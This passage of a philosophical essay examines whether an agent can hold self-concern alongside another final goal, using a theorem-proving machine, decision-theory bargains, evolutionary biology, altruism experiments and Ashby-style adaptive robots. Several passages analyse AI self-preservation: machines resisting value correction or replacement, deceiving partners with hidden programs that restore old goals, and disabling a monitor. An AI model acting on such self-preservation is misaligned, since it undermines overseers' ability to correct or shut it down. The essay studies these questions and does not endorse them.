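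Bostrom, following Omohundro, allows some exceptions. An agent may delete part of its goal if storing or processing that part takes too many resources, given the small chance that it will ever affect a decision. A self-concern with a weight of one in a thousand could be deleted for this reason, though such a simple goal would take little storage. A G that can be finished could also be deleted, since a mind that has proved every theorem on its list can drop the list and keep only S. Bostrom also mentions agents with final goals about their own goals, such as a wish to become compassionate. A theorem-prover that wanted to be less afraid of destruction would have a reason to lower its weight on self-concern.

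### When others respond to what an agent wants

The largest exception concerns other agents. Miller and colleagues say that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. They argue that this can happen because others can see what the agent wants and treat it accordingly, so changing its goal sometimes serves the current goal better than changing only its other behaviour.

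In the simplest case, an artificial agent promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she had done so, rewarding her would no longer serve the agent's interests. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. The agent would do better if it visibly gave itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. MacIntosh (2022) defends such changes. On this view, if forming an intention to keep a promise or carry out a threat would advance an agent's aims, the agent is rational to revise those aims so that following through advances them too. Someone in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where two suspects would both gain if neither betrayed the other, would have to come to care more about keeping promises than about getting a short prison sentence.

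The same pressure acts on the weight given to self-concern. Suppose the theorem-prover's owners distrust machines that care strongly about their own survival, and there is a 40% chance that they will destroy it at once unless it visibly lowers this weight from 0.5 to 0.1. If it refuses, it has a 60% chance of a life worth 450, for an expected value of 270. If it agrees, it will live boldly, which is worth 400 by its present goal. It should therefore give up most of its self-concern, partly in order to survive, and would do so whenever the chance of destruction was above about 11%. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a similar case, in which criminal systems accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid incarceration.

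Other people might want the weight to go up, so that they can control the machine by threatening to destroy it. The machine would then have a reason to make itself visibly fearless, much as Miller and colleagues' agent gives itself an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail. It is not settled when an agent ought to give in. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that orders a paperclip-maximiser to care about preserving ecosystems instead. He suspects that predicting how a superintelligence would reason may depend on which decision theory is correct. So social pressure can change the mixture, but in no particular direction.

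A series of such bargains can leave an agent with a goal it would never have agreed to adopt at the start. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip-maximiser and a thumbtack-maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks make the change worthwhile under their shared goal. The original paperclip-maximiser ends up hating paperclips, although it consented to each change.

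When it first changed its goal, the agent could have prevented this by adding a clause that forbids any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. But the clause makes the agent less useful as an ally, because partners will worry that its older goals still constrain it, and that it has only pretended to change or has hidden a program that will restore its old goal later. A theorem-prover could protect its mixture with the same kind of clause, but partners would trust it less for the same reasons.

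### The timing problem

All of this assumes that an instrumentally rational agent has to keep its goals unless changing them serves those goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies this. On the usual definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also gives, an agent is instrumentally rational insofar as it adopts suitable means to its ends. The paper argues that an agent that abandons a goal need not violate this requirement at any time, because it has not yet failed to achieve the goal while it still has it, and it no longer needs means to the goal after abandoning it.

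In one case from the debate, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she did not turn down cake while she had the goal. The three authors accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent might have other reasons to keep its goals, for instance if it chooses its ends on the basis of reasons. But they argue that Omohundro and Bostrom rely on instrumental rationality alone, which does not prohibit giving up a goal.

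In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is necessary for that. The paper's answer is that any failure comes after Marian has stopped wanting a blue wall, so she never fails at a goal she has. The critic responds that not taking the necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not the failure comes later.

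The critic seems right about Marian. She wants the wall to be blue even if she later stops wanting it. Another participant makes the point formally by distinguishing two kinds of agent. An agent that adds up future outcomes as scored by its current values will protect those values. An agent that scores them by whatever values it will have at each time would like to switch at once to values that are very easy to satisfy, which is the fault that Everitt and colleagues identify.

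The timing argument is more convincing about wants that matter to someone only while she has them. A woman who enjoys chess need not see it as a loss if next year she will enjoy Go instead. This is a problem for the enactivist version of the added-goal reply, which explains G as a habit. A mind in the habit of proving theorems may not care whether it will still have the habit in ten years. But a wish to exist in ten years is about the future, as Marian's is, and losing it would make the mind take more risks with its existence. Reflection would then protect S but not G. A mind that wants the theorems proved, no matter who proves them, has a reason to protect both.

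### What counts as the self

Whether S helps protect G depends on what has to persist for the agent to survive. Bostrom suggests that if software agents can swap memories and personalities as well as bodies, it might be better to tell them apart by their final values, and continuity of goals could be "a key aspect of survival".

Suppose a company offers the theorem-prover a place on extremely secure servers, which would raise its survival score from 400 to 1,000. The condition is that the company replaces its interest in theorems with an interest in bookkeeping, so its score for theorems falls to zero. With the weight on self-concern fixed at 0.5, the mind's choice depends on what S measures. If S measures whether the running process continues, the offer is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, which beats the 450 of a moderate life, so the mind accepts. If S measures whether a mind that wants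 theorems continues, accepting amounts to being destroyed, so the offer is worth nothing and the mind refuses.

If the self is the running process, S gives the agent a reason to drop G whenever doing so helps the process survive, and the agent's only reason to keep G is the weight it gives G itself. If the self includes the agent's values, S is also a reason to keep G.

A designer who wants G to last might therefore build the second kind of self. But such a mind could count every correction of its values as a partial death and resist it. It would also hardly care about itself in any ordinary sense, since it could let someone erase it as long as a copy with the same values was running elsewhere. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a system with copies would usually still want to preserve itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than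 of theirs, but this again makes its survival a means rather than a final goal.

The care argument also requires a self of the first kind, since Jonas's organism has its metabolism at stake, not a set of values. Someone who defends the added-goal reply by saying that S will protect G has therefore replaced the self-concern that the care argument requires with a different one.

Human beings seem to have both concerns. A mother might refuse a drug that would give her thirty more years but end her love for her children, perhaps partly because the survivor would not really be her. She would also run from a fire. A designer could give a machine both concerns but would have to weight each separately, and one would be a reason to accept the company's offer while the other would be a reason to refuse it.

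### Means that become ends

Reflection can protect a goal only from changes that the agent notices and can prevent. People are not very good at noticing or preventing changes to their goals. Bostrom says that we often seem happy to let our final goals drift, perhaps because we do not know exactly what they are.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described how something a person first does as a means can become something she wants for its own sake, even after the original purpose has gone. He called this the functional autonomy of motives. For example, a retired sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still longs for it, and a miser who began saving out of need keeps hoarding when he is rich. Allport accepted that such motives may grow out of a few original drives, but denied that the drives still power them.

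If a machine learned to value as ends the things it first pursued only as means, it could acquire self-concern without anybody adding it. Survival is a means to most long tasks, so a machine that began by wanting only to prove theorems would spend years protecting its hardware, and might come to value its own safety as an end. This would not help the care theorist, because the self-concern would result from the machine's competence and so could not explain it.

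The same process could supply G. A machine that began by caring only about survival, and that sold theorems to pay for its servers, might come to value theorems for their own sake. But only activities that were once useful to the machine could become ends in this way. That excludes many of Bostrom's examples, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, which a machine would probably never have needed to do to support itself.

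In a mind that starts with both goals, the balance between them could shift with circumstances. Suppose the theorem-prover spends a dangerous decade making backups and guarding its power supply. If these activities become ends in themselves, it may continue them after the danger has passed and have little time for mathematics. A safe decade could have the opposite effect. The new end may not be self-concern, though. A miser comes to want money itself rather than the security it was meant to provide, and a mind could similarly come to value backups for themselves and make far more than its survival requires.

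Functional autonomy describes a pattern, and in any one case it is hard to show that the old motive has gone. The miser may still fear poverty, and the sailor may miss his friends more than the sea. Whether a machine would show the pattern depends on how it learns. If its utility function is in a file that learning cannot alter, experience can change its beliefs and methods but not its final goals. If its goals are spread through the same network that stores everything else it has learned, further learning could change them too.

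### Goals and the concepts that express them

A mind's values can also change because its concepts change. Miller and colleagues mention a machine that wants to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven, and then works out that heaven does not exist. Its old goal does not determine what it should want next. Researchers call this an ontological crisis.

The "obliqueness thesis" is a more general claim of this kind. According to the thesis, a mind's beliefs and values can't be neatly separated, and becoming more intelligent will change some of its values as well as improve its beliefs. Different minds need not end up with the same values, though. The name refers to Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. If all minds converged on the same goals as they became more intelligent, the relation would be a diagonal line. The thesis is that the actual relation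 lies between the two.

An agent's choices alone do not show how much they depend on its beliefs and how much on its values. Suppose one mind thinks there is a 2% chance of a power failure and counts the failure as a loss of 50. Another thinks the chance is 1% and counts the loss as 100. Each expects to lose 1, so both will pay the same for a generator. We could say that the second mind has more self-concern, or that the first is more pessimistic. In the formula (1 − w)·G + w·S, the weight w is separate from the agent's estimates of danger. The two may not be separate in a mind that learned its fears from experience. If such a mind learned that the world is safer than it seemed, what looked like its self-concern could decrease.

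This argument is weaker than it looks, because the two minds would respond differently to evidence. If both learned that the true chance was 1%, the first would pay half as much as before and the second would pay the same. An observer could therefore partly distinguish their beliefs from their values by watching their choices over time. The point about concepts does not depend on this and is harder to answer.

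Learning probably affects S more than it affects our theorem-prover's G. "Theorem" is a very stable concept. The mind might come to wonder whether a proof that nobody can follow should count, but it would still want most of what it wanted before. "Me" is much less stable for a piece of software. Once the mind learns that it can pause, run in two places or merge with a later version of itself, it has to decide which of these count as surviving. The argument for goal preservation doesn't help here, because the mind is supposed to judge the new concept by its old goal, and that goal may not determine an answer. If G were something vaguer, such as beauty or human flourishing, it could shift more than S.

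These considerations make it less likely that a mind will keep its original mixture after it has learned a great deal. They do not refute the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it, because they do not show that a capable mind with a fixed mixture is impossible. A change in the mixture need not be a fault, since a self-concern that could never be revised would fall short of care as Spivak describes it.

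### Which agents remain

Some writers think that self-perpetuation eventually prevails whatever agents think or learn. Freestone argues in *There is only one goal or drive* that Bostrom is wrong to treat survival as a means, because survival is the nearest thing to a final goal that anything has, and other goals appear only as they aid it. His main example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. It glows only when enough of its own kind are around it, as happens inside a squid but not in open water, where light would attract predators. The glow camouflages the squid against the night sky, and the squid feeds the bacteria. It would be strange to say that the bacteria persist in order to glow. Similarly, a paperclip-maximiser that doesn't put survival before paperclips will not last long enough to make any.

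Freestone admits that his principle, that things which fail to perpetuate themselves tend to disappear, is a tautology. We can't infer from it what any agent wants. Suppose a thousand cautious agents give self-concern a weight of 0.5 and each have a 99% chance of surviving any given year, while a thousand bolder agents give it a weight of 0.1 and each have a 95% chance. After fifty years, about 60% of the cautious agents (0.99⁵⁰) and about 8% of the bold ones (0.95⁵⁰) remain. The average weight has risen from 0.3 among the original agents to about 0.45 among the survivors, but no survivor's own weight has changed, and the 77 or so remaining bold agents are as willing to take risks as they were at the start.

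If agents make imperfect copies of themselves, selection can also produce weights that no agent had at the start. Even then, selection works by changing which agents exist, so it does not support the claim that a mixed goal is unstable within a mind. It is a reason to expect certain mixtures to be rare where they make agents less likely to survive or be copied.

The calculation also assumes that cautious agents are cautious because of self-concern. An agent that wants only theorems, and protects itself only so that it can produce them, could have the same 99% chance of surviving and would do just as well. Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot favour one motive over another when both lead to the same actions.

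Miller and colleagues' most extreme case combines selection with reflection. Many equally advanced agents compete for resources, and any that falls slightly behind its peers dies. Each day, agents meet in pairs to play a game in which they can reliably cooperate only by showing each other that they want to. The more of its goal an agent devotes to influencing others in this way, the more resources it gets. Farsighted agents deliberately increase this share and the rest die out, so the share approaches 100%. The agents would all be better off if they agreed on a limit, but each could gain by secretly exceeding it.

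The competition could erode an agent's self-concern along with its goal of making paperclips, even though Miller and colleagues describe the resulting goals as optimised for survival. The goals that make an agent attractive as an ally or dangerous as an enemy include wanting to keep its promises and wanting revenge even when revenge leaves it worse off. An agent that would die before it betrayed a friend is a better ally than one that wants above all to live. The competition also need not produce a single winning goal. If aggressive agents do best among passive ones and worst among each other, both kinds will persist. Miller and colleagues also expect the weight on paperclips to stay above zero, since a paperclip-maximiser would probably have agreed only to changes that increased the expected number of paperclips.

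The philosopher Nick Land expects selection to favour intelligence that seeks more intelligence. He holds that competition turns agency into the pursuit of self-preservation, resources and greater ability. His followers grant that a paperclip-maximiser is possible, but argue that it would be at a disadvantage because it must keep translating "paperclip" into its ever more sophisticated picture of the world, while a rival that wants only to become more capable does not have to.

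Even if the burden is real, it may be small. If two agents put everything into growth, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9.9% because of its interest in paperclips, the first will be less than 5% larger after fifty years. Making paperclips takes far more resources than wanting them, but a patient agent can delay it. An agent that gets far enough ahead might also stop its rivals from competing at all. It would still need all its intelligence to stay in control, as Land's followers answer, but it could use that intelligence to pursue paperclips.

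If Land is right, S has no better prospects than G. An agent that cares about its own persistence has a reason to resist replacement by a more intelligent successor, and would lose to agents that don't mind being replaced.

For artificial systems, persistence also depends largely on people, who decide which systems to run, copy and delete. Francis Heylighen observes that people choose these systems for their usefulness. If people like the bold theorem-provers better and install 10% more of them each year, the bold population grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 a year. After fifty years there are about 9,000 bold agents and still only 605 cautious ones. Any installation rate above about 4.2% a year would outweigh the advantage of caution.

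A reader of Freestone's essay raised a similar objection. An AI perpetuates itself mainly by satisfying its developers, who then upgrade it and give it more computing power, so it could easily end up wanting to satisfy them rather than to persist, just as many people want sex but not children. Freestone replied that if enough people wanted sex but not children, humanity would start to disappear. This reply doesn't apply to the AI, which would still survive as long as its developers kept it running. If developers prefer machines that let themselves be switched off, a machine with self-concern may be less likely to survive than one without it.

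## Evidence from animals and people

Unlike the imaginary theorem-prover, real animals and people have to combine staying alive with other goals. If self-concern tended to dominate or reshape any goal held alongside it, their behaviour should show it.

### Survival and reproduction

The antechinus is a small Australian marsupial whose males mate during a single season, at about eleven months old, and die within two to three weeks. According to *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, one copulation can last 12 to 14 hours, and the males use up their reserves of energy and nitrogen. Rising stress hormones suppress their immune systems and cause bleeding and infections. Only castrated males can survive the season, and the others die however many mates they found. *Response of the Agile Antechinus to Habitat Edge, Configuration and Condition* reports that males of one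 species, the agile antechinus, also feed less while breeding and eventually cannot get enough food to maintain themselves.

The male antechinus is evidence against the strictest version of the care argument, which holds that things matter to an organism only through its own continuation. Females evidently matter to him even though pursuing them kills him, so a living thing that maintains itself can have a motive that does not serve its survival. But he presumably doesn't know that mating will kill him, and he may want only to mate, not to have offspring. We can therefore learn little from him about how a mind would balance two ends that it knew were in conflict.

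In most species the conflict is less drastic. An animal has limited resources, and each round of breeding makes it less likely to survive to the next. An animal that can expect few further offspring therefore has less to lose by putting more into its present ones. Biologists call this extra effort terminal investment. *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment* tested for it in male Pacific field crickets. Older males produced larger sperm packets than younger ones, although they also called more slowly. A simulated infection, which should also have signalled that death was near, had no consistent effect.

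Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance* that a threat to survival could equally lead an animal to breed less now to protect its chances of breeding later. They pooled experiments on many species and found that older animals shifted more strongly towards reproduction after an immune challenge than younger ones did.

The theorem-prover would also take more risks as it aged, without any change in its goals. Under a weighted sum, the number of theorems it requires to accept a given risk is proportional to the years it has left. With a weight of 0.5 on self-concern and fifty years to go, it required more than ten theorems to accept a 1% risk of destruction. With ten years to go, it would require more than two. The weight would still be 0.5, though someone watching might think that its self-concern was fading. The crickets' behaviour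 likewise isn't evidence that one motive has changed another.

### Offspring as part of the self

A care theorist can object that an animal continues through its offspring, so it does not really give up its own continuation when it dies for them. If so, the sacrifices for offspring or relatives that Jaeger treats as an exception could be cases of self-concern.

This protects the care argument from the antechinus example but creates serious problems for it. Jonas's organism has its metabolism at stake, and a father's metabolism stops when he dies, whatever happens to his children. If his genes must continue instead, the argument from precariousness no longer explains why he cares. Oddly, it would also follow that a man with an identical twin would have little to lose by dying, and that a woman who ran into a fire for her adopted daughter would not be saving any part of herself.

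The objector could include the adopted daughter by defining the self as whatever a person identifies with, but that definition would hardly restrict final goals at all. People also identify with football clubs, countries and branches of mathematics. If theorems can be part of a theorem-prover's self, then wanting theorems is a form of self-concern, and so is wanting nearly anything else.

### Why self-love needs other desires

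In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the English clergyman Joseph Butler objects to a similarly broad use of the term "self-love". Some people hold that all action comes from self-love, since every desire a person acts on is her own, and so is the pleasure of satisfying it. Butler answers that if we use the term this way, nobody could act from anything else, and we would need new words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates her own advantage from someone who rushes to certain ruin for friendship or revenge.

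Butler uses "self-love" for a general desire for one's own happiness. He contrasts it with "particular" passions for external things, such as food, honour or another person's good. Eating gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone only because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. Happiness consists in satisfying these appetites and passions, and self-love can only prompt people to satisfy them. Butler concludes that if self-love "wholly engrosses us", we cannot be happy, because we have no other desires to satisfy. Even short of that extreme, someone who focuses too much on her own interest will miss enjoyments that others have the attention to notice.

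If this is right, self-love depends on other final goals, and a person has a self-interested reason not to let it dominate those goals. Butler also denies that self-love is especially opposed to benevolence. He argues that it leaves out the good of others only in the way that it leaves out love of the arts, by being about something else. If so, a second final goal could exist beside self-love whatever that goal was for, though pursuing some goals requires more sacrifice than pursuing others.

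But Butler's argument has gaps. A hedonist, who thinks people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain, can say that we want food as a means, because hunger is unpleasant and eating stops it. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of jasmine, also don't seem to satisfy any earlier desire. More importantly for mixed goals, Butler's self-love aims at happiness, while S aims at persistence. A machine could fully satisfy S by lasting a million years without enjoying any of it, and Butler gives such a machine no reason to want anything else. He also treats people's passions as part of a given human nature, so he does not argue that any other passion could replace them.

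### Would evolution build a second final goal?

Psychological egoists believe that all of a person's final goals are self-interested, and that people want others to do well only as a means to those goals. Psychological altruists believe that some final goals are for the good of others. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that natural selection is unlikely to have made people pure egoists. In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, Stich (2006) reconstructs their argument in detail and rejects it.

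Sober and Wilson concentrate on parents. Human children need a great deal of help for many years, so selection must have made parents want to provide it. It could have made them want their children to do well for its own sake, made them hedonists who feel good when their children do well and bad when they do not, or given them both motives. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think the altruistic design would have been harder to evolve or would use more energy, but they think it would be more reliable than the hedonistic one.

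One of their reasons is that a hedonistic parent will help her child only if believing the child is in trouble distresses her enough, and this connection will sometimes fail. Stich replies that evolution has relied on such connections elsewhere. For example, the sight of a tiger causes far more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away, as it must if we are to flee.

Another reason is that two motives are more reliable than one. If each motive alone would get a parent to help on 90% of the occasions when her child needs it, and the two fail independently, a parent with both fails on only 1% of occasions instead of 10%. Stich accepts that backups improve reliability but notes that they have drawbacks. People have only one heart and one liver, although a spare would sometimes save them. Sober and Wilson do not show that the benefits of a second motive would outweigh its drawbacks.

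Stich gives more weight to their argument about learning. A hedonistic parent helps her children because she believes that helping will make her feel better or that not helping will make her feel worse. If experience persuades her otherwise, she should lose interest in helping, and her children may die. If a parent wants her children to do well for their own sake, her motivation doesn't depend on such a belief.

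Stich replies that evidence might not be able to dislodge the hedonist's belief. On Noam Chomsky's account of language, for example, people follow rules of grammar that they cannot observe in themselves, and they keep following them even if their theories about the rules are mistaken. Stich calls such belief-like states "sub-doxastic". A parent with a sub-doxastic state that linked helping to her own comfort would be an egoist, but she would look after her children as reliably as an altruist would. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled this out. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2013), he still considered it far from clear that psychological altruism exists.

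The added-goal reply depends on this dispute less than it might seem to, because neither kind of parent wants only to survive. Feeding a baby does not keep the parent alive, so a parent whose only final goal was her own survival would do it only for some benefit to herself, such as support in old age, or because she wrongly believed that her life depended on it. The hedonist has a second final goal, pleasure, which leads people to smoke and to climb dangerous mountains. Egoism, if true, would limit what people can want for its own sake, but it would not reduce all their goals to survival.

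Stich's sticky states suggest another way to build a machine that works towards an arbitrary goal. A designer could give it self-concern as its only final goal, along with an unshakeable state to the effect that proving theorems keeps it alive. Unlike Armstrong's threatened agent, this machine would have no monitor to disable. But a very capable machine would keep finding evidence that its survival depends on electricity and not on theorems, and it would have to reason well about its own safety without ever accepting what that evidence shows. Sticky states seem better suited to matters that are hard to check, such as a parent's own feelings, than to a machine's power supply.

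### Helping a stranger who is in pain

The psychologist Daniel Batson ran experiments to look for altruistic motives. He and four colleagues published the best known of these in 1981. Each participant, a female student, watched a recording of an actress, believing it was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. After two rounds, Elaine appeared to be suffering, and the experimenter asked the participant whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

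Batson's team told some participants that they had to watch only the first two rounds, so they could refuse to take the shocks and leave. The others would have to watch the remaining rounds if they refused. The team also varied empathy by showing each participant a questionnaire on which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to her own or very different. The table shows the share who agreed to take the shocks.

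| | Could leave easily | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the participant (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the participant (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that someone who helps only to stop feeling upset should help less often when she can simply leave, whereas leaving doesn't achieve the goal of someone who wants to end the other person's suffering. Only the participants with low empathy behaved as egoism predicts. Each condition had just eleven participants, so 18% is two people and 91% is ten. In a second experiment, Batson's team gave participants a placebo and led them to blame it for either their distress or their sympathy. Of those who thought their remaining feeling was mainly distress, 33% helped when leaving was easy and 75% when it was not. Of those who thought it was mainly sympathy, 83% helped when leaving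 was easy and 58% when it was not. According to In-Mind, more than half a dozen experiments based on the same reasoning have produced consistent results.

Egoists proposed other selfish motives that an easy exit would not remove. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) list the ones that Batson's group tested, including the wish to avoid social disapproval, guilt or shame. To test the fear of disapproval, experimenters ensured that nobody would think badly of a person who refused, and people who felt more empathy still offered more help. Because a person who leaves may keep thinking about the victim, later experimenters also made it easy to put her out of mind, and again empathic people helped more. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, concluded that people have several kinds of motive for helping, some egoistic and some altruistic.

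Cialdini and his co-authors suggested instead that when people take another person's perspective, they come to see part of themselves in that person, so helping is not selfless. In their studies, this sense of "oneness" predicted how willing people were to help, and empathy added little to that prediction. Batson disputed both their measures and their conclusion.

Even if the oneness explanation were right, it would not support the care argument, for the same reason that counting children as part of the self does not. A participant who takes Elaine's shocks is still hurt herself, however much she feels that she and Elaine overlap. And if reading a questionnaire is enough to extend the self to a stranger, self-concern is compatible with a very wide range of goals.

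A more serious limitation is that the experiments set concern for another person against discomfort, not death. In a 1983 follow-up, Batson and other colleagues described the shocks as clearly painful though not harmful, and even participants who felt mainly empathy then tended to leave if they could. We would expect this from a mixed goal that gives moderate weight to the other person's welfare. The same motives produce generosity when helping requires little sacrifice and look like pure self-interest when it requires a lot, just as the theorem-prover's self-concern seems strong or weak depending on what people offer it.

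### Reminders of death

None of these experiments tests reshaping, in which self-concern changes what else a person values. Terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski proposed in the 1980s, implies that something like reshaping is common. According to the theory, people manage their fear of death by holding to a cultural worldview that gives their lives a purpose beyond survival. If so, reminding people of death should make them defend that worldview more strongly.

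In an early experiment summarised in Macmillan's *Worldview Defense after Mortality Reminders*, judges who had just thought about their own deaths set an average bail of $455 for a prostitute, compared with $50 in the control group. *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990) reports three later experiments on how reminders of death affect people's reactions to those who support or threaten their worldview. In a 1994 study, Americans who had imagined their own death expressed more pro-American views than those who had imagined watching television.

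By 2010, Brian Burke and two colleagues had combined 277 experiments in a meta-analysis. They found an average correlation of 0.35 between the reminder and the response, or a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation between the groups, which is large for a short writing exercise. But Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) note in *Registered Replication Report* that some of the published studies had as few as 17 participants. Results from small studies vary widely, and if journals mainly publish the striking ones, the published average will be too high.

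Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated the 1994 study on a much larger scale. Some laboratories used a procedure agreed with experts on the theory, and others designed their own. The study could not reproduce the effect with either kind of procedure, in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, report an overall difference of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17) for the larger sample of 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants. Even the top of that interval is less than a quarter of the average effect in the meta-analysis.

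Supporters of the theory objected that the project had not followed its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 participants in each condition at each laboratory. When Armand Chatard and two colleagues, one of them Pyszczynski, kept only laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect. Other exclusion rules were also defensible. The original researchers had said, for instance, that the effect might appear only in white, American-born participants who identified strongly with the United States. Hoogeveen and colleagues therefore analysed the data under 45 combinations of exclusion rules. They used Bayesian methods, which can distinguish evidence against an effect from a lack of evidence for it, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

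Other results also cast doubt on the effects of death reminders, though not all do. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all*, pooled a set of their own experiments and found effects that did not differ significantly from zero. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects* combined 64 results on whether death reminders make people follow whichever social norm is prominent. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but the estimates shrank after corrections for publication bias. By contrast, *Managing the terror of publication bias* examined the distribution of significant results in 860 published studies and concluded that some of the effects are real.

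The reminders do bring death to mind. In Rife and colleagues' own experiment, with 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories, people who had written about their deaths produced more death-related words in a later task than people who had written about dental pain. It remains doubtful that thinking about death then leads people to defend their values. There may well be a small effect in some circumstances, but the evidence does not support the large, general effect that the meta-analysis suggested.

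Even a large effect would have been awkward for the care theorist, because it would have suggested that self-concern strengthens whatever values a person already has instead of replacing them with values that serve survival. The Americans became more attached to America, and the theory being tested predicts that people elsewhere would become more attached to their own cultures. A theorem-prover with this psychology would care even more about theorems when its life was in danger. The experiments also measure responses within minutes of a reminder, so they could not detect values changing gradually over decades.

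### From evolved minds to designed ones

A single example would prove that a mixed goal is possible, and ordinary parents come close to being one. They want to live and they want their children to flourish, and most keep both wishes for decades without either one deciding nearly every choice. If Stich's egoist is right, the parents' second goal is actually their own pleasure or comfort, but that is still a goal other than survival.

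It is much harder to learn from animals and people whether self-concern could be added to any final goal at all. Evolution produced their basic motives because those motives helped their ancestors leave descendants, and a desire to count grains of sand would not have helped. The lack of animals with such a desire is therefore weak evidence that a designer could not build an agent with it. Selection among artificial agents need not favor the same motives, since people decide which agents to copy.

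Evidence from evolved minds also cannot show that self-concern is necessary for open-ended competence. Every animal that copes well with the world has a metabolism to maintain and ancestors that survived long enough to breed, so nobody can check whether an otherwise similar animal without these features would still notice what matters. The care theorist would expect this correlation, but so would anyone who accepts natural selection.

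Finally, the balance that people strike may depend on how long they live. Someone who risks her life for a stranger stands to lose a few decades at most, while a machine with the same weight on self-concern might expect to last five thousand years. Under the weighted-sum formula, a theorem-prover with that life expectancy and a weight of 0.5 would require more than a thousand theorems to accept a 1% risk, a hundred times as many as one that expected to last fifty years. Half of those theorems would compensate for the risk to its own survival. A designer who copied human motives exactly could therefore still build a machine far more cautious than any human.

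## Experiments with artificial agents that have needs and tasks

A researcher who builds an artificial agent can choose both its needs and its task, whereas evolution gave animals and people their motives. The agents researchers have built this way are very simple, and most exist only in simulation. Their advantage is that a researcher can disrupt the task without changing the need, and see whether the need helps the agent recover.

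### Ashby's ultrastable system

Much of this work goes back to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and his book *Design for a Brain* (1952). Ashby called a quantity an essential variable if an organism has to keep it within limits to survive, as people do with their body temperature and blood sugar. In his account, an organism adapts through two feedback loops. In the first, it senses its surroundings, acts on them and senses the result. The second runs from the essential variables to the settings that determine how the organism responds. These settings change only when an essential variable goes outside its limits, and then they change at random until the organism happens on behavior that brings the variable back. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

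Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, from four connected electrical units. Each unit had a needle whose position stood for an essential variable. If a needle swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit selected new electrical settings at random. When Ashby reversed one of the connections by hand, the needles ran to their limits, and the switches kept moving until they reached a combination that held the needles near the centre again.

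The homeostat had no description of its surroundings and no list of the faults that might matter. Anything that disturbed a needle set off the search, including faults that Ashby had not thought of. This is roughly what we would expect from the care argument for a system that has something to keep within limits. But random search is very slow in a large system. If a machine had ten switches with 25 positions each, and only one combination worked, finding it at one try per second would take more than a million years. Ashby thought that real organisms avoid this problem by adapting in nearly independent parts.

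The homeostat also had no task. Any behaviour that kept its needles near the centre was as good as any other, so its self-concern, if we can call it that, could be fully satisfied. A designer who wants such a machine to perform a task as well has to decide how to connect that task to the essential variables.

### Di Paolo's light-seeking robots

Di Paolo, who argues that concern cannot be an added component, tried one answer in a simulation published in 2000. A robot with two light sensors and two motors had to approach a series of lights. Its controller was a network of eight neurons, each connected to all the others. A neuron's incoming connections changed only while its activity was outside a certain range. The neurons' activity therefore served as Ashby's essential variables.

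Di Paolo set the connections by artificial evolution rather than by hand. A program scored many controllers, copied the best with small random changes, and repeated this over many generations. The program scored controllers on approaching lights and on keeping their neurons within range.

He then swapped the left and right sensors of the evolved robots, much as psychologists have asked people to wear goggles that turn the visual field around. Robots that had steered towards lights now steered away from them. No robot had met this problem during evolution, so a remedy for it could not have been selected. In about half of the runs that had produced robots with long-term stability, the robots recovered. Driving away from the lights pushed their neurons out of range, which caused the connections to change. After a while the robots approached lights again, and their neurons were back in range.

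Di Paolo's explanation for the other half is that evolution can satisfy two requirements at once in more than one way. In some controllers the requirements had come to depend on each other, so the neurons stayed in range only while the robot was approaching lights. In others the requirements merely did not interfere with each other. After the swap, a robot with this second kind of controller drove away from every light, but its essential variables stayed in range, so its connections did not change.

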